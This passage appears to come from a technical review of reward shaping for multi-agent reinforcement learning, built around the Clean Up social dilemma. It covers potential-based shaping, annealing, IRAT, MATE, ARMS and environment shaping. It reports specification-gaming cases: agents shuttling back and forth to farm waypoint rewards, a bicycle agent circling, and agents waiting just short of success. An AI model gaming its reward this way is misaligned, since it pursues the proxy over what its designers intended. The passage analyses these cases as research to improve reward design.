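The $\gamma$ in the bonus must also match the learning algorithm's. Suppose a designer gives the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to an agent that discounts at 0.99. The sum no longer cancels, leaving an extra reward of $0.01 \times \Phi$ on every step. With 100 units in the river, that is a penalty of 0.01 per step for as long as the river stays that dirty. This small penalty acts as a permanent reward for a clean river, which the designer was trying to avoid.

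### The last step of the episode

Clean Up episodes stop, usually after 1000 steps, so $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ doesn't vanish by itself. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where this term changes which of two final states an agent prefers. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the second, so it learns to prefer the worthless state whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1.

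Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode ends, including when it stops at a time limit. The same state keeps its usual potential when the game passes through it earlier. The table shows the effect in the river example, again with $\gamma = 1$ and 100 units of pollution at the start.

| Course of the episode | Bonus before the last step | Bonus on the last step | Total |
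|---|---|---|---|
| Agents clean the river and keep it clean | +1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pollution stays at 100 units | 0 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pollution rises to 150 units | −0.50 | +1.50 | 1.00 |

The final reward of 1.50 in the worst episode only gives back the 0.50 that the agent lost when the river got dirtier, plus the 1.00 that every agent receives in every episode. Without a final reward, the totals would be 1.00, 0 and −0.50, so each unit less pollution in the river on the last step would add 0.01 to the agent's total. The agent could let the waste pile up all episode and clear it just before the end, too late for any more apples to grow.

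When $\gamma = 1$, the final potential can also be another number, as long as it is the same for every ending. ELLA similarly cancels its bonuses with a subtraction after a successful episode, but leaves them in place after a failure.

### How discounting pays agents to wait

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the individual payments look odd. Suppose the river has 100 units of pollution, so its potential is −1. If nothing changes, the agent receives

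$$0.99 \times (-1) - (-1) = 0.01$$

on that step for doing nothing. If it removes one unit, it receives 0.0199. If a new unit appears, it still receives 0.0001. At 200 units, the payment for doing nothing doubles to 0.02.

These bonuses leave the best policies unchanged. An agent that stands beside 100 units of waste forever collects 0.01 per step, for a discounted total of exactly 1. An agent that could clear the whole river in one step would receive the same total at once and nothing afterwards. Removing a unit always earns a bonus 0.0099 larger on that step than leaving it.

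*Reward Machines* (2020) describes the same side effect in a coffee-fetching task with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its automatically computed potentials give the agent a bonus of 0.09 for each step it waits before it has the coffee and 0.1 for each step it waits afterwards. Breaking a decoration ends the episode badly but still gives a bonus of 0.9 or 1.0, because the potential is zero at every ending and negative in every earlier state.

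A positive potential has the opposite fault. Suppose the designer scores the river at 0.01 per *clean* unit, and 200 units are clean. The potential is 2, and a step on which nothing happens costs 0.02. Removing one unit costs 0.0101 and removing two costs 0.0002. An agent would have to remove three units in a single step to receive anything. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general limit. An improvement of $\delta$ earns a negative payment whenever

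$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s).$$

They suggest adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final one. Adding 1 to the original river potential gives $0.01 \times (100 - P)$, where $P$ is the number of units of pollution. At 100 units, the bonus is now 0 for doing nothing, 0.0099 for removing one unit and −0.0099 for adding one. Removing a unit earns a positive bonus, and adding one a negative bonus, at any pollution level from 2 to 198 units. The drawback is that an agent with a clean river receives a bonus of −1.00 on the last step. Müller and Kudenko warn that a shift like this can make agents seek or avoid endings for the wrong reason early in training, especially when episodes are short.

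### Equilibria with several agents

When several agents learn together, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that the bonus does not change the Nash equilibria. With the other agents' policies fixed, the bonus shifts agent $i$'s return by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whichever policy it follows, so a change of policy that gained it nothing before still gains it nothing. Lu and colleagues independently prove the same result, let each agent have its own potential, and show that the potential-based form is necessary here too.

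The condition on the last step matters just as much with several agents. Devlin and Kudenko used a game in which the first of two players can choose a safe branch worth 9 or a risky one. On the risky branch, both get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. A mismatch is never an equilibrium, because the first player could have taken the safe branch. Grześ ended the game as soon as it reached one of these outcomes and gave the mismatch a large potential. If that potential is 30 and there is no discounting, a mismatch is worth 20, more than any other outcome, so it becomes an equilibrium.

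Even when the bonus leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, it can change which one a group reaches. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of agents for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times.

- Without shaping, the agents reached the best equilibrium 72% of the time.
- With a potential that rose along the path to the matching choice, they reached it 100% of the time. After only 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to play it than the unshaped agents ever became.
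- With a potential that rose towards the mismatch, they reached it 0% of the time and settled on the safe branch. They did not settle on the mismatch, although it had the highest potential.

Another set of agents received bonuses of 5 for entering the first state, 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch, which did not have the potential form. These agents did learn to mismatch. Excluding the 5 that every agent gets, a mismatch gave them a reward of 10 + 30 − 10 = 30, and a match gave them 10 + 10 = 20.

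Devlin and Kudenko explain the first three results through exploration. For agents that choose actions by comparing their estimated values, shaping with a fixed potential has exactly the same effect on learning as raising the initial estimates of $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$. The potential acts as a starting belief about which states are good. A single learner with enough experience eventually corrects a wrong belief. In a group, the belief also affects what the other agents experience, so the group may have settled on a different set of policies by the time the belief is corrected.

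### What this means for free-riding

In a social dilemma, the same guarantee also preserves the bad equilibria. Potential-based shaping subtracts the same number from both sides of the greed inequality, $R_d(k) > R_c(k)$, so it moves both curves of the Schelling diagram up or down together without changing the gap between them. With such a bonus, the human players would still have gained 93 apples by defecting among four cooperators.

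In the invented five-agent river, a flat bonus of 0.30 per unit was enough to bring in a third cleaner. A potential-based bonus, whether 0.30 or 300, would bring in no one once the agents understood the game. Because it leaves the best policies unchanged at any size, it can't distort the objective, but it also can't give agents an added incentive to keep cleaning.

The bonus could still help a group that is stuck at a worse equilibrium than it could reach. SocialJax has a threshold of three cleaners, so a group can get stuck with nobody cleaning. But if exactly three agents are cleaning, none of them gains by stopping, because the apples would stop growing, so the better equilibrium may be stable once a group finds it. A river potential rewards the first agent as soon as it removes waste, long before any apples appear, which makes it more likely that three inexperienced agents will be cleaning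 at the same time.

*Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) studies a similar case. A potential can affect which equilibrium the agents reach in the repeated game, which has several, but not in the one-shot game, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko report that in this study one shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

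### Which agent receives the payment

The river potential depends only on the river, so every agent with that potential receives the same shaping reward. If one of five agents removes three units, all five receive 0.03, including the one eating apples at the other end of the map. The state bonus has the same weakness, but here no agent gains from it over the whole episode.

Each agent may have its own potential, so a designer can base part of it on the agent's position, for example −0.001 times the agent's distance from the nearest waste. The agent then gains 0.02 by walking 20 cells to the river and loses 0.02 by walking back to the orchard. An agent that stays in the orchard gets nothing for a teammate's walk. This part and the part that rewards removing waste need sensible weights, because removing the nearest piece makes the next one the nearest. If that piece is four cells further away,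 the agent receives 0.01 for the removal and loses 0.004 for the distance.

A potential can reward an agent for its own cleaning only if it includes a record of that cleaning. Let $c_i$ be the number of units that agent $i$ has removed so far in the episode, and let $\Phi_i = 0.01\,c_i$. With $\gamma = 1$, the agent receives 0.01 for each unit, just as under a flat bonus, and a free-rider receives nothing. But $c_i$ never falls during the episode, so an agent that removed 80 units loses the full 0.80 on the last step.

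The count has to be part of the state, otherwise the potential isn't a function of the state at all. Ng and colleagues did the same in a grid world where an agent had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal. They enlarged the state to record the flags already collected. With four flags and a goal, and $n$ flags collected, their potential was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

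where $t$ is a rough guess at the number of steps the whole task takes. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of $t$. It is an estimate of the return still to come, which in that world was −1 for every remaining step. Klassen notes that a perfect estimate would make learning easy, since the optimal value of every state in the shaped game would be zero.

A count of past cleaning is a poor estimate of how many apples lie ahead because the river, unlike a collected flag, can return to its earlier state. The count keeps rising even if all the waste has come back. The river's present condition is a better estimate, but it doesn't show which agents cleaned it.

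### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for instance because a program is learning it. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the guarantee survives if each potential is the one in force when the agent visited the state:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t).$$

Here $t$ and $t'$ are the times when the agent reached $s$ and $s'$. The program must store the old potential rather than recalculate it. Suppose an agent removes three units at 0.01 each, the designer then halves the weight to 0.005, and the three units return. If the program recalculates both potentials with the new weight, the agent has gained 0.03 but loses only 0.015. With the stored value, the change of weight itself produces a bonus, and the sum cancels as before. The potential must still be zero at the end of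 the episode.

To test the result, Devlin and Kudenko used potentials that never settled. An agent in a maze received a reward of −1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal, with a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every step. It learned more slowly than an agent without shaping but still found the shortest route, which took 41 steps. A potential biased against the goal also delayed learning, but the agent still found the shortest route.

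In the coordination game, now with a safe outcome worth 5, unshaped agents reached the best equilibrium less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials reached it more often, even when the potentials favoured the mismatch. The random potentials contained no useful knowledge about the game and only made the agents explore differently. Better results from a shaped group are therefore weak evidence that its potential was well designed, unless the experiment also includes a random potential for comparison.

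### Bonuses that depend on the agent's history

Some bonuses depend on much more than the present state. Exploration bonuses, for example, often reward an agent for reaching situations that a second network cannot yet predict, so they depend on everything that network has been trained on. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) extends a method from *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) to convert such bonuses into a form that keeps the best policies the same.

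The agent receives its bonus $F_n$ as usual on every step except the last. There it receives

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n,$$

which cancels everything it has collected, adjusted for the delay. The method assumes that a bonus never depends on the agent's later actions. A payment for waste the agent has just removed satisfies this. A reward for "empowerment", which measures how much an agent's future actions could affect the world, does not.

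Forbes and colleagues see an advantage in deducting the bonuses late, because the agent is slow to discover that they are worthless in the long run. But they also note that if the bonuses are mostly positive, the reward at the last step is very negative, and the agent may at first learn that the end of an episode is bad. Their second version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus to reduce this problem.

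In Clean Up, the final deduction could be very large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1000 steps, cancelling a bonus of 0.01 from the first step requires a deduction of about 229. An agent that removed one unit every ten steps would face a final deduction of more than 2,000, several times the reward a good player gets from apples. The potential based on the agent's own count avoids this by deducting a small amount at each step. An agent that has removed 80 units loses 0.008 per step and then another 0.80 at the end. But once it has removed 99 units, the per-step deduction cancels the bonus for removing the next one.

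Forbes and colleagues' more general method, generalised reward matching, lets the designer choose when to cancel each bonus. Every bonus must be cancelled exactly once in total, and never before the agent has received it. If each 0.01 bonus is cancelled 50 steps later, the deduction is only about 0.0165. Cancelling a bonus on the same step is also allowed, but leaves the agent with no bonus.

In tests on Cliff Walking and DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent needs a key to open a door, both methods kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. According to the paper, the method also applies to multi-agent systems because it is compatible with the earlier equilibrium proofs.

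### How much it helps in practice

The guarantee that the best policies stay the same doesn't mean that agents will learn faster. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews twelve families of methods and finds that the theory of when shaping makes a problem easier is much less developed than the theory of when it is safe.

Even an ideal potential can fail to help if the agent's initial value estimates are too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko used the true value of every state as the potential for an agent in a 25-by-25 grid world. When its initial estimates were 1 or −1, the agent had still not converged after 100,000 training steps. With estimates of zero, it converged fast but took longer to become steady. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action before it can tell which is best. If they start too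 low, the first mediocre action it tries looks good, so it keeps repeating that action. Setting a network's initial estimates is difficult in deep reinforcement learning, so Müller and Kudenko prefer to shift the potential instead.

With A3C or PPO, the bonus also helps only temporarily. Before the value estimate has learned anything about the bonus, cleaning earns more than the estimate predicts and so becomes more likely. With training, the estimate approaches $V(s) - \Phi(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value without the bonus. The potentials in the estimate then cancel those in the bonus, and the update is the same as it would have been without shaping. If the group has found no apples by then, the bonus can no longer help it learn. A flat bonus keeps rewarding the cleaner for as long as the designer gives it.

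*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if the only main reward is for reaching a goal and the final potential is zero, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return. In Clean Up, an episode in which every agent cleans the river but nobody eats would score no better than one in which they all stand still. To make learning faster, the paper therefore allows a nonzero final potential, which gives up the guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

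Common programming choices can also break the cancellation. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the parts of modern systems that put the guarantees at risk. Suppose a program divides each reward by a running standard deviation, which rises from 0.1 to 0.5 once the agents start eating. Removing three units before the change adds 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3 to the reward, but their return afterwards subtracts only 0.03 / 0.5 = 0.06. Clipping does more damage, because it would cut a final deduction of 2,000 to 1 and leave the agent with nearly all its bonuses. A designer can check for such errors by adding up the discounted bonuses that reach the learning algorithm, which should total $-\Phi(s_0)$ in every episode.

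## Fading the bonus out or keeping it apart from the main objective

Potential-based shaping protects the main objective by restricting the form of the bonus. Other methods allow a bonus of any form and try to keep it from changing the final policy's goal. A designer can shrink the bonus to zero during training, train a separate policy on it, or let a program learn a denser version of the main reward. Some methods help agents learn without any bonus.

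### A bonus that shrinks to zero

Annealing multiplies the bonus by a weight that falls during training. On a linear schedule lasting $T$ steps, the weight at step $t$ is

$$w(t) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{t}{T}\right),$$

and an agent that removes $n$ units of pollution on that step receives a bonus of $w(t)\,b\,n$ on top of its apples. Suppose that $b = 0.01$, the schedule lasts 10 million steps and training lasts 25 million. Removing one unit earns 0.01 at the start, 0.005 after 5 million steps and nothing after 10 million. For the last 15 million steps, the agents learn from apples alone.

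If the bonus schedule ends before the group regularly grows apples, the agents are left with a reward they almost never receive. They can then lose the skill they had started to learn, because PPO's entropy term favours random actions and the reward is too rare to counteract this.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed this kind of forgetting after an abrupt switch. In one of their games, five predators chase two faster prey. For the first half of training, each predator earned a reward for approaching and hitting prey. For the second half, it earned only a team reward, which requires at least two predators to hit the same prey. The predators gradually forgot what they had learned, and their performance ended up close to that of agents trained only on the team reward.

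A similar switch worked better in a football game, where the agents were already scoring goals before the switch and scored more afterwards. A designer might therefore start the fade once the agents regularly earn the main reward, rather than after a fixed number of steps.

An abrupt end also makes the agents' value estimates wrong. Take a cleaner that earns 0.2 per step in bonuses. At a discount factor of 0.99, future bonuses add 20 to its value estimate. On the first step without a bonus, they contribute

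$$0 + 0.99 \times 20 - 20 = -0.2$$

to the advantage $A_t$, so the update makes cleaning less likely until the estimate catches up. On the 10-million-step schedule, the weight falls by only 0.001 percentage points every 100 steps, which gives the estimate time to adjust.

If the fade ends too late, agents train on the wrong objective for too long. In the football game, agents trained only on rewards for skills such as passing and shooting scored fewer goals after about 15 million steps, because they had found better ways to collect those rewards. By the time a late fade ends, the policy may also have become less random, so the agents rarely try anything else.

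Annealing is common in Overcooked. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions each of MEP and HSP, methods that prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with a varied population. One version of each had step rewards that faded out, and the other had only the reward for delivering soup. The table gives average scores with unfamiliar partners, excluding step rewards.

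| Kitchen | MEP, deliveries only | MEP, fading step rewards | HSP, deliveries only | HSP, fading step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 4.6 | 40.3 | 10.2 | 41.1 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 5.6 | 16.6 | −1.9 | 29.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 2.4 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 21.4 |
| Bothway Coordination | 13.1 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 55.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 133.5 | 127.4 | 130.9 | 134.0 |

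In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can work largely alone, the agents learned well from the delivery reward, and the step rewards made little difference. The step rewards helped most in Coordination Ring, where scores were four to nine times as high with them as without. Each average comes from three training runs, and results sometimes vary a lot between runs. For example, HSP's average score of 41.8 in Bothway Coordination has a standard deviation of 37.

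The comparison shows that step rewards can help, but it doesn't show whether fading them helps, because no version kept them at full strength. It doesn't compare fading schedules either. In the published settings, the training run and the shaping schedule both last 10 million timesteps, so the step rewards would reach zero only as training ended. The agents would therefore have had almost no practice with deliveries as their only reward.

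### One policy for the bonus and another for the main reward

Wang and colleagues' 2022 method, Individual Reward Assisted Team Policy Learning (IRAT), trains two policies for each agent at once, an individual policy that learns from the bonus and a team policy that learns from the main reward. This avoids having to time a switch. Only the individual policy acts during training, and the team policy learns from the resulting experience. After training, the team policy acts instead.

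Guidance passes between them through a penalty for being different. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. Leaving out some details, the two policies maximise

$$J_{\text{individual}} = J_{\text{bonus}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}, \qquad J_{\text{team}} = J_{\text{main}} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

At first, $\beta$ is large and $\alpha$ is small, so the team policy copies the individual policy and learns its skills. As training continues, $\beta$ shrinks and $\alpha$ grows, so the individual policy moves towards the team policy and spends more time in situations that earn the main reward. Another rule makes the individual policy's updates larger when they bring the two policies closer together and smaller when they push them apart.

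The team policy also learns from actions chosen by the individual policy, so IRAT weights each action by the team policy's probability of choosing it divided by the individual policy's. If those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. PPO discards many updates when the weight is far from 1, so the team policy needs to stay close to the individual policy early on.

Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the method on bonuses that conflicted with the main reward to different degrees:

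- In the predator game, the bonus was helpful but didn't teach predators to hunt together. Agents trained on it alone did fairly well, and adding the team reward to it made them *worse*. IRAT did best.
- In a search game, four agents had to find two landmarks, and at least two agents had to reach a landmark together for it to count. The bonus penalised distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark, so finding one suddenly brought a larger penalty for being far from the other. Agents learned to wait just short of success. The other methods found at most one landmark, while IRAT earned more.
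- In an attack game, three agents had to meet at a landmark smaller than they were, but the bonus penalised collisions. IRAT agents accepted the collisions and earned much more team reward than any other method.

In the football game, IRAT reached about six goals per match within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Agents trained only on goals eventually scored as many, near the end of the 50-million-step run, but agents trained on the sum of the goal reward and the bonus finished lower. So in this game the bonus sped up learning when a separate policy learned from it, but limited the final score when it was added to the goal reward.

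IRAT never adds the bonus to the team policy's reward, but the bonus still affects that policy's objective through the KL penalty until $\beta$ reaches zero. The team policy also gets all its experience from the individual policy. In an experiment that removed the individual policy's pull towards the team policy, the individual policy went back to collecting bonuses and the team policy learned less.

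Yang, Meyer and de Nijs (2025), in *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias*, separate the objectives further. In their framework, MATE, each agent has one policy for each bonus and one for the main reward. A controller chooses which policy acts at each step and learns only from the main reward. All the policies learn from the same experience, whichever one produced it. The bonuses can be any size because MATE never adds them to the main reward.

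According to Yang and colleagues (2025), the framework converges to the optimal policy with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every state and action. Q-learning can learn about one policy from experience that another produced. PPO normally can't, so they add a correction for the difference between the policies. The evidence for the PPO version is experimental.

One test of MATE was a StarCraft battle between small teams of marines, with a main reward of 1 for winning and a bonus for damage dealt. The bonus did not reward staying alive. Agents trained on the bonus alone won about half their battles, as did agents trained on the sum of both rewards. Agents trained on the main reward alone won too rarely to learn from it. Agents trained with MATE or IRAT won close to 100% of their battles. The result is clear, but it comes from one map with one bonus.

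A trained MATE agent keeps using the policies it trained on bonuses, whereas a trained IRAT agent acts only on its team policy. In Clean Up, MATE's controller could learn to run a cleaning policy when the river is dirty and a harvesting policy when apples are ripe. Melting Pot's background players also combine separate behaviours, but a hand-written rule switches between them.

Both methods assume that the agents share the main reward. Keeping the bonus separate leaves the main objective unchanged, including any incentive to free-ride. If each agent in Clean Up trained its second policy on its own apples, that policy would learn to free-ride. A MATE controller would learn to use the cleaning policy only when cleaning increased the agent's own harvest.

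### Learning a denser reward from rankings

In the methods so far, the designer has to invent the bonus. *ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) trains a neural network to produce one from the main reward. The network gives each action a reward based on what the agent observes at that moment. The agents then learn from this reward instead of the main one.

ARMS alternates between training the agents on the current learned reward and improving that reward. To improve it, the program takes pairs of short recorded segments and checks which earned more main reward. If $F(A)$ and $F(B)$ are the learned rewards added up over the two segments, the network's probability that A is better is

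$$P(A \text{ better than } B) = \frac{e^{F(A)}}{e^{F(A)} + e^{F(B)}}.$$

Totals of 1.5 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.73. If A really did earn more, training raises this number by increasing $F(A)$ relative to $F(B)$. (As printed, the paper's loss increases the reward of the *worse* segment, which must be a slip in the notation.)

Abboud and Gal prove that replacing the reward preserves the Nash equilibria if the new reward ranks all of an agent's possible histories exactly as the old one did, whatever fixed policies the other agents follow. The proof also requires that nothing in the game happens at random. Clean Up does not meet this condition because waste and apples appear at random.

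When outcomes depend on chance, a learned reward can rank them correctly and still lead an agent to the wrong choice. Suppose an agent can have three apples for certain or an even chance of ten or none. The gamble is better because it yields five apples on average. A learned reward of 0 for no apples, 3 for three and 4 for ten ranks the outcomes correctly, but it gives the gamble an average reward of only 2, so the agent would choose the three apples.

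The experiments used a navigation task in which agents on a grid repeatedly travel to new goals without blocking one another. The original reward was 0.01 for each waypoint reached along a planned path. To make it sparse, the researchers gave agents the accumulated amount at intervals. The table shows the total original reward that 16 agents collected during training with independent PPO.

| Steps between payments | No shaping | Potential-based shaping | ARMS |
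|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1619 | 1601 | 2249 |
| 20 | 1213 | 1307 | 2156 |
| 30 | 763 | 905 | 1800 |

ARMS collected more at every interval, although it had no advantage when payment was immediate. However, many of its agents weren't reaching their goals. With the exploration setting used in these runs, the 16 agents together averaged about half a goal per 256-step episode. They could collect waypoint rewards by moving back and forth, and training the reward network on this behaviour reinforced it.

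Raising PPO's exploration coefficient from 0.023 to 0.35 increased the result to about eight goals per episode, with wide variation. On 50 new maps, the ARMS agents also had fewer collisions, about 2.0 per step compared with 2.9 without shaping. But the earlier failure suggests that ARMS can preserve a loophole in the waypoint reward. That reward was a stand-in for reaching goals, and a network that learns to rank behaviour by it can learn the loophole too.

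Abboud and Gal caution that shaping may change the learned policy, even though its main purpose is to speed up learning. In Clean Up, even a perfect ranking would leave free-riding in place, because a network that ranks each agent's history by how many apples that agent ate has to rank a free-rider above a cleaner who ate fewer.

### Giving information instead of a bonus

Guidance doesn't have to be part of the reward if the learner can use other information. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a language model writes a Python program that controls ten agents in Clean Up. The researchers run the program, report the results to the model and ask for an improved version, three times in all. They always instruct the model to maximise the reward per agent.

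In one condition, the model receives only its previous program and the average reward. In the other, it also receives four social measures, with a definition of each:

- Efficiency is the group's total reward per step.
- Equality is 1 when all agents earn the same, and falls as their rewards become less equal.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards, so it is low if the apples run out early.
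- Peace is the average number of agents that the penalty beam has not put out of play.

The extra measures helped both models. The table shows the average results over three runs, each tested on five random seeds.

| Model and feedback | Efficiency | Equality | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 | 386 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reward and social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 | 433 |
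| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 | 233 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reward and social measures | 1.37 | 0.09 | 295 |

The paper's explanation is "feedback aliasing", meaning that different mistakes can produce the same score. A group with too few cleaners runs short of apples, while one with too many wastes time and loses reward on unnecessary shots. Both groups may earn the same average reward, but they need opposite corrections. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, and low equality suggests too much, because the cleaners are the ones who lose time and reward.

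The programs fit this explanation. Models given the social measures wrote programs that assign more cleaners as pollution rises, while models given only the reward wrote programs that assign fixed roles. In Gathering, a companion game without this ambiguity, adding the social measures made almost no difference to efficiency.

With only three runs per condition and overlapping ranges, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The model may also have treated equality as a goal, even though its instructions presented it only as information. But the result shows that a designer can report how much a group cleans without rewarding the cleaning. An ordinary reinforcement learner has no obvious use for such a report, because its update rule responds only to rewards.

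This setup also avoids the incentive obstacle because one program controls all ten agents and the model writes it to raise their average reward. Letting one agent exploit the others would not help with that. If separate models wrote programs for separate agents, they might use the same information to free-ride more effectively.

### Making the early game easier

Environment shaping changes the training environment but not the reward. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev et al., 2020) defines it as changing either the starting conditions or the way the environment responds to actions. In the paper's hunting task, an agent must pick up an axe and catch a deer. Early in training, some deer walk towards the agent. Once it has caught them, only deer that run away remain, so the task becomes harder by itself.

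They compared environment shaping with several kinds of reward shaping, including penalties for distance and rewards for picking up useful objects. The agents learned over one long life without restarts, and the researchers tested them in the original, harder world. Environment shaping gave better results across the tasks, most clearly in hunting and in a factory task where other workers were helpful at first. Poorly chosen bonuses sometimes taught the agent a different policy from the one that was best for the main reward.

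Co-Reyes and colleagues also found that random changes in the world could help agents learn, even when the changes weren't designed to make the world easier. In one comparison, agents in an unchanging world solved none of the test tasks, while agents in a more changeable one solved 70%. The changes put agents in situations they would not have reached on their own. Too much randomness made learning harder.

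These were single-agent tasks, but the idea could also apply to the learning obstacle in Clean Up. A designer could start with a cleaning beam that removes far more waste than usual, then weaken it as the agents improved. In the version of the game where apples stop growing at 32% pollution, a shot that reduced pollution from 32% to 16% would raise the chance of an apple regrowing from zero to 0.015, while a normal shot near the threshold raises it by less than 0.001.

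Starting with a clean river is simpler but may not be enough, because agents can then find apples without learning what cleaning does. In SocialJax, the river is clean for the first 50 steps, and selfish agents still learned policies that earned nothing.

Agents can also learn habits in an easier world that fail in the normal one. An agent trained with a powerful beam might fire once and go back to the orchard, which wouldn't work with the normal beam. The designer therefore has to decide how fast to remove the help, as with annealing, but here the agent earns reward only for apples throughout.

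### Whether cleaning lasts after payment stops

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, studied whether cooperation lasts after a planning agent stops rewarding it. The planner gave extra rewards and punishments to learners in simple social dilemmas, accounting for how these would change the learners' behavior. The learners came to cooperate, and when the researchers switched the planner off, cooperation remained stable in some games, but others needed continued intervention.

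The payoffs in three textbook games show why. In each game, two players choose whether to cooperate, and the table gives one player's payoff.

| Game | Both cooperate | Defects alone | Cooperates alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Once both players cooperate, neither has a reason to stop, so a temporary payment can have a permanent effect. In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting on a cooperative partner, so mutual cooperation breaks down when the payment ends. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players end up defecting. In chicken, one player can keep cooperating, because it gets 2 by cooperating with a defector and only 1 if both defect.

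Even in the stag hunt, the bonus has to last until each player cooperates more than half the time. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, the expected payoff without the bonus is $4p + (1-p) = 1 + 3p$ for cooperating and $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$ for defecting, so cooperating is better only if $p$ is above one half. If the bonus stops when each player cooperates 40% of the time, cooperating earns 2.2 and defecting earns 2.4, so they drift back to defection. At 60%, cooperating earns 2.8 and defecting earns 2.6, so cooperation can grow without the bonus.

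Clean Up can resemble more than one of these games. The human study found greed but no fear, as in chicken, so some agents, but not all, are likely to keep cleaning after the payments end. SocialJax's version is more like a stag hunt because it has a threshold of three cleaners. Temporary payments could get three agents to clean, and they would then have reason to continue, although a fourth could do better in the orchard.

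In the invented five-agent river, agents would stop cleaning one at a time as the bonus was annealed. Suppose all five are skilled, the bonus falls from 0.60 per unit of pollution to zero over 10 million steps, and agents switch as soon as harvesting earns them more reward than cleaning.

| Steps since the fade began | Bonus per unit | Cleaners | Apples per step for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 million | 0.60 to 0.45 | 4 | 0.90 |
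| 2.5 to 5 million | 0.45 to 0.30 | 3 | 0.84 |
| 5 to 9.2 million | 0.30 to 0.05 | 2 | 0.72 |
| After 9.2 million | below 0.05 | 1 | 0.45 |

A slower fade would only delay the departures. The group still gains from the temporary bonus if its members would never have learned to clean without it, but it ends up with half the apples it could eat.

Real learners would react more slowly. An agent that almost always cleans has few chances to discover that it would now earn more in the orchard, so it may keep cleaning for some time after the bonus ends. If the designer stops training as soon as the bonus ends, the agents will keep cleaning because their policies no longer change. That may be all the designer needs, but the policies won't have adjusted to a reward of apples alone.

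Where cooperation does need continued support, the amount needed may shrink. Baumann and colleagues found that the extra incentives their planner needed decreased over time. A fine for defecting shows how this can happen. Once every player cooperates, nobody pays the fine, but it still has to remain in force.

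## How agents come to pursue the bonus, and how to test for it

After training, agents may keep looking for waste in a clean river while ripe apples go uneaten. The reward may have made constant cleaning the best policy. The agents may have settled on cleaning before they found a better policy. Or they may have learned to clean when it was useful and kept doing it in a new situation where it isn't. A smaller bonus would correct the first problem but might do nothing for the other two, so it helps to know the cause before changing the bonus.

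### Bonuses that make the wrong policy best

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to teach an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function."

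Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is 1 for each metre gained and that the goal is 1000 metres away. A lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius is about 126 metres long. Each lap takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal and then 40 metres back, so it earns 40. After 25 laps, the bicycle has earned as much as it would by riding straight to the goal. Leaving aside any reward for arriving, circling is the better policy if the episode allows more than 25 laps.

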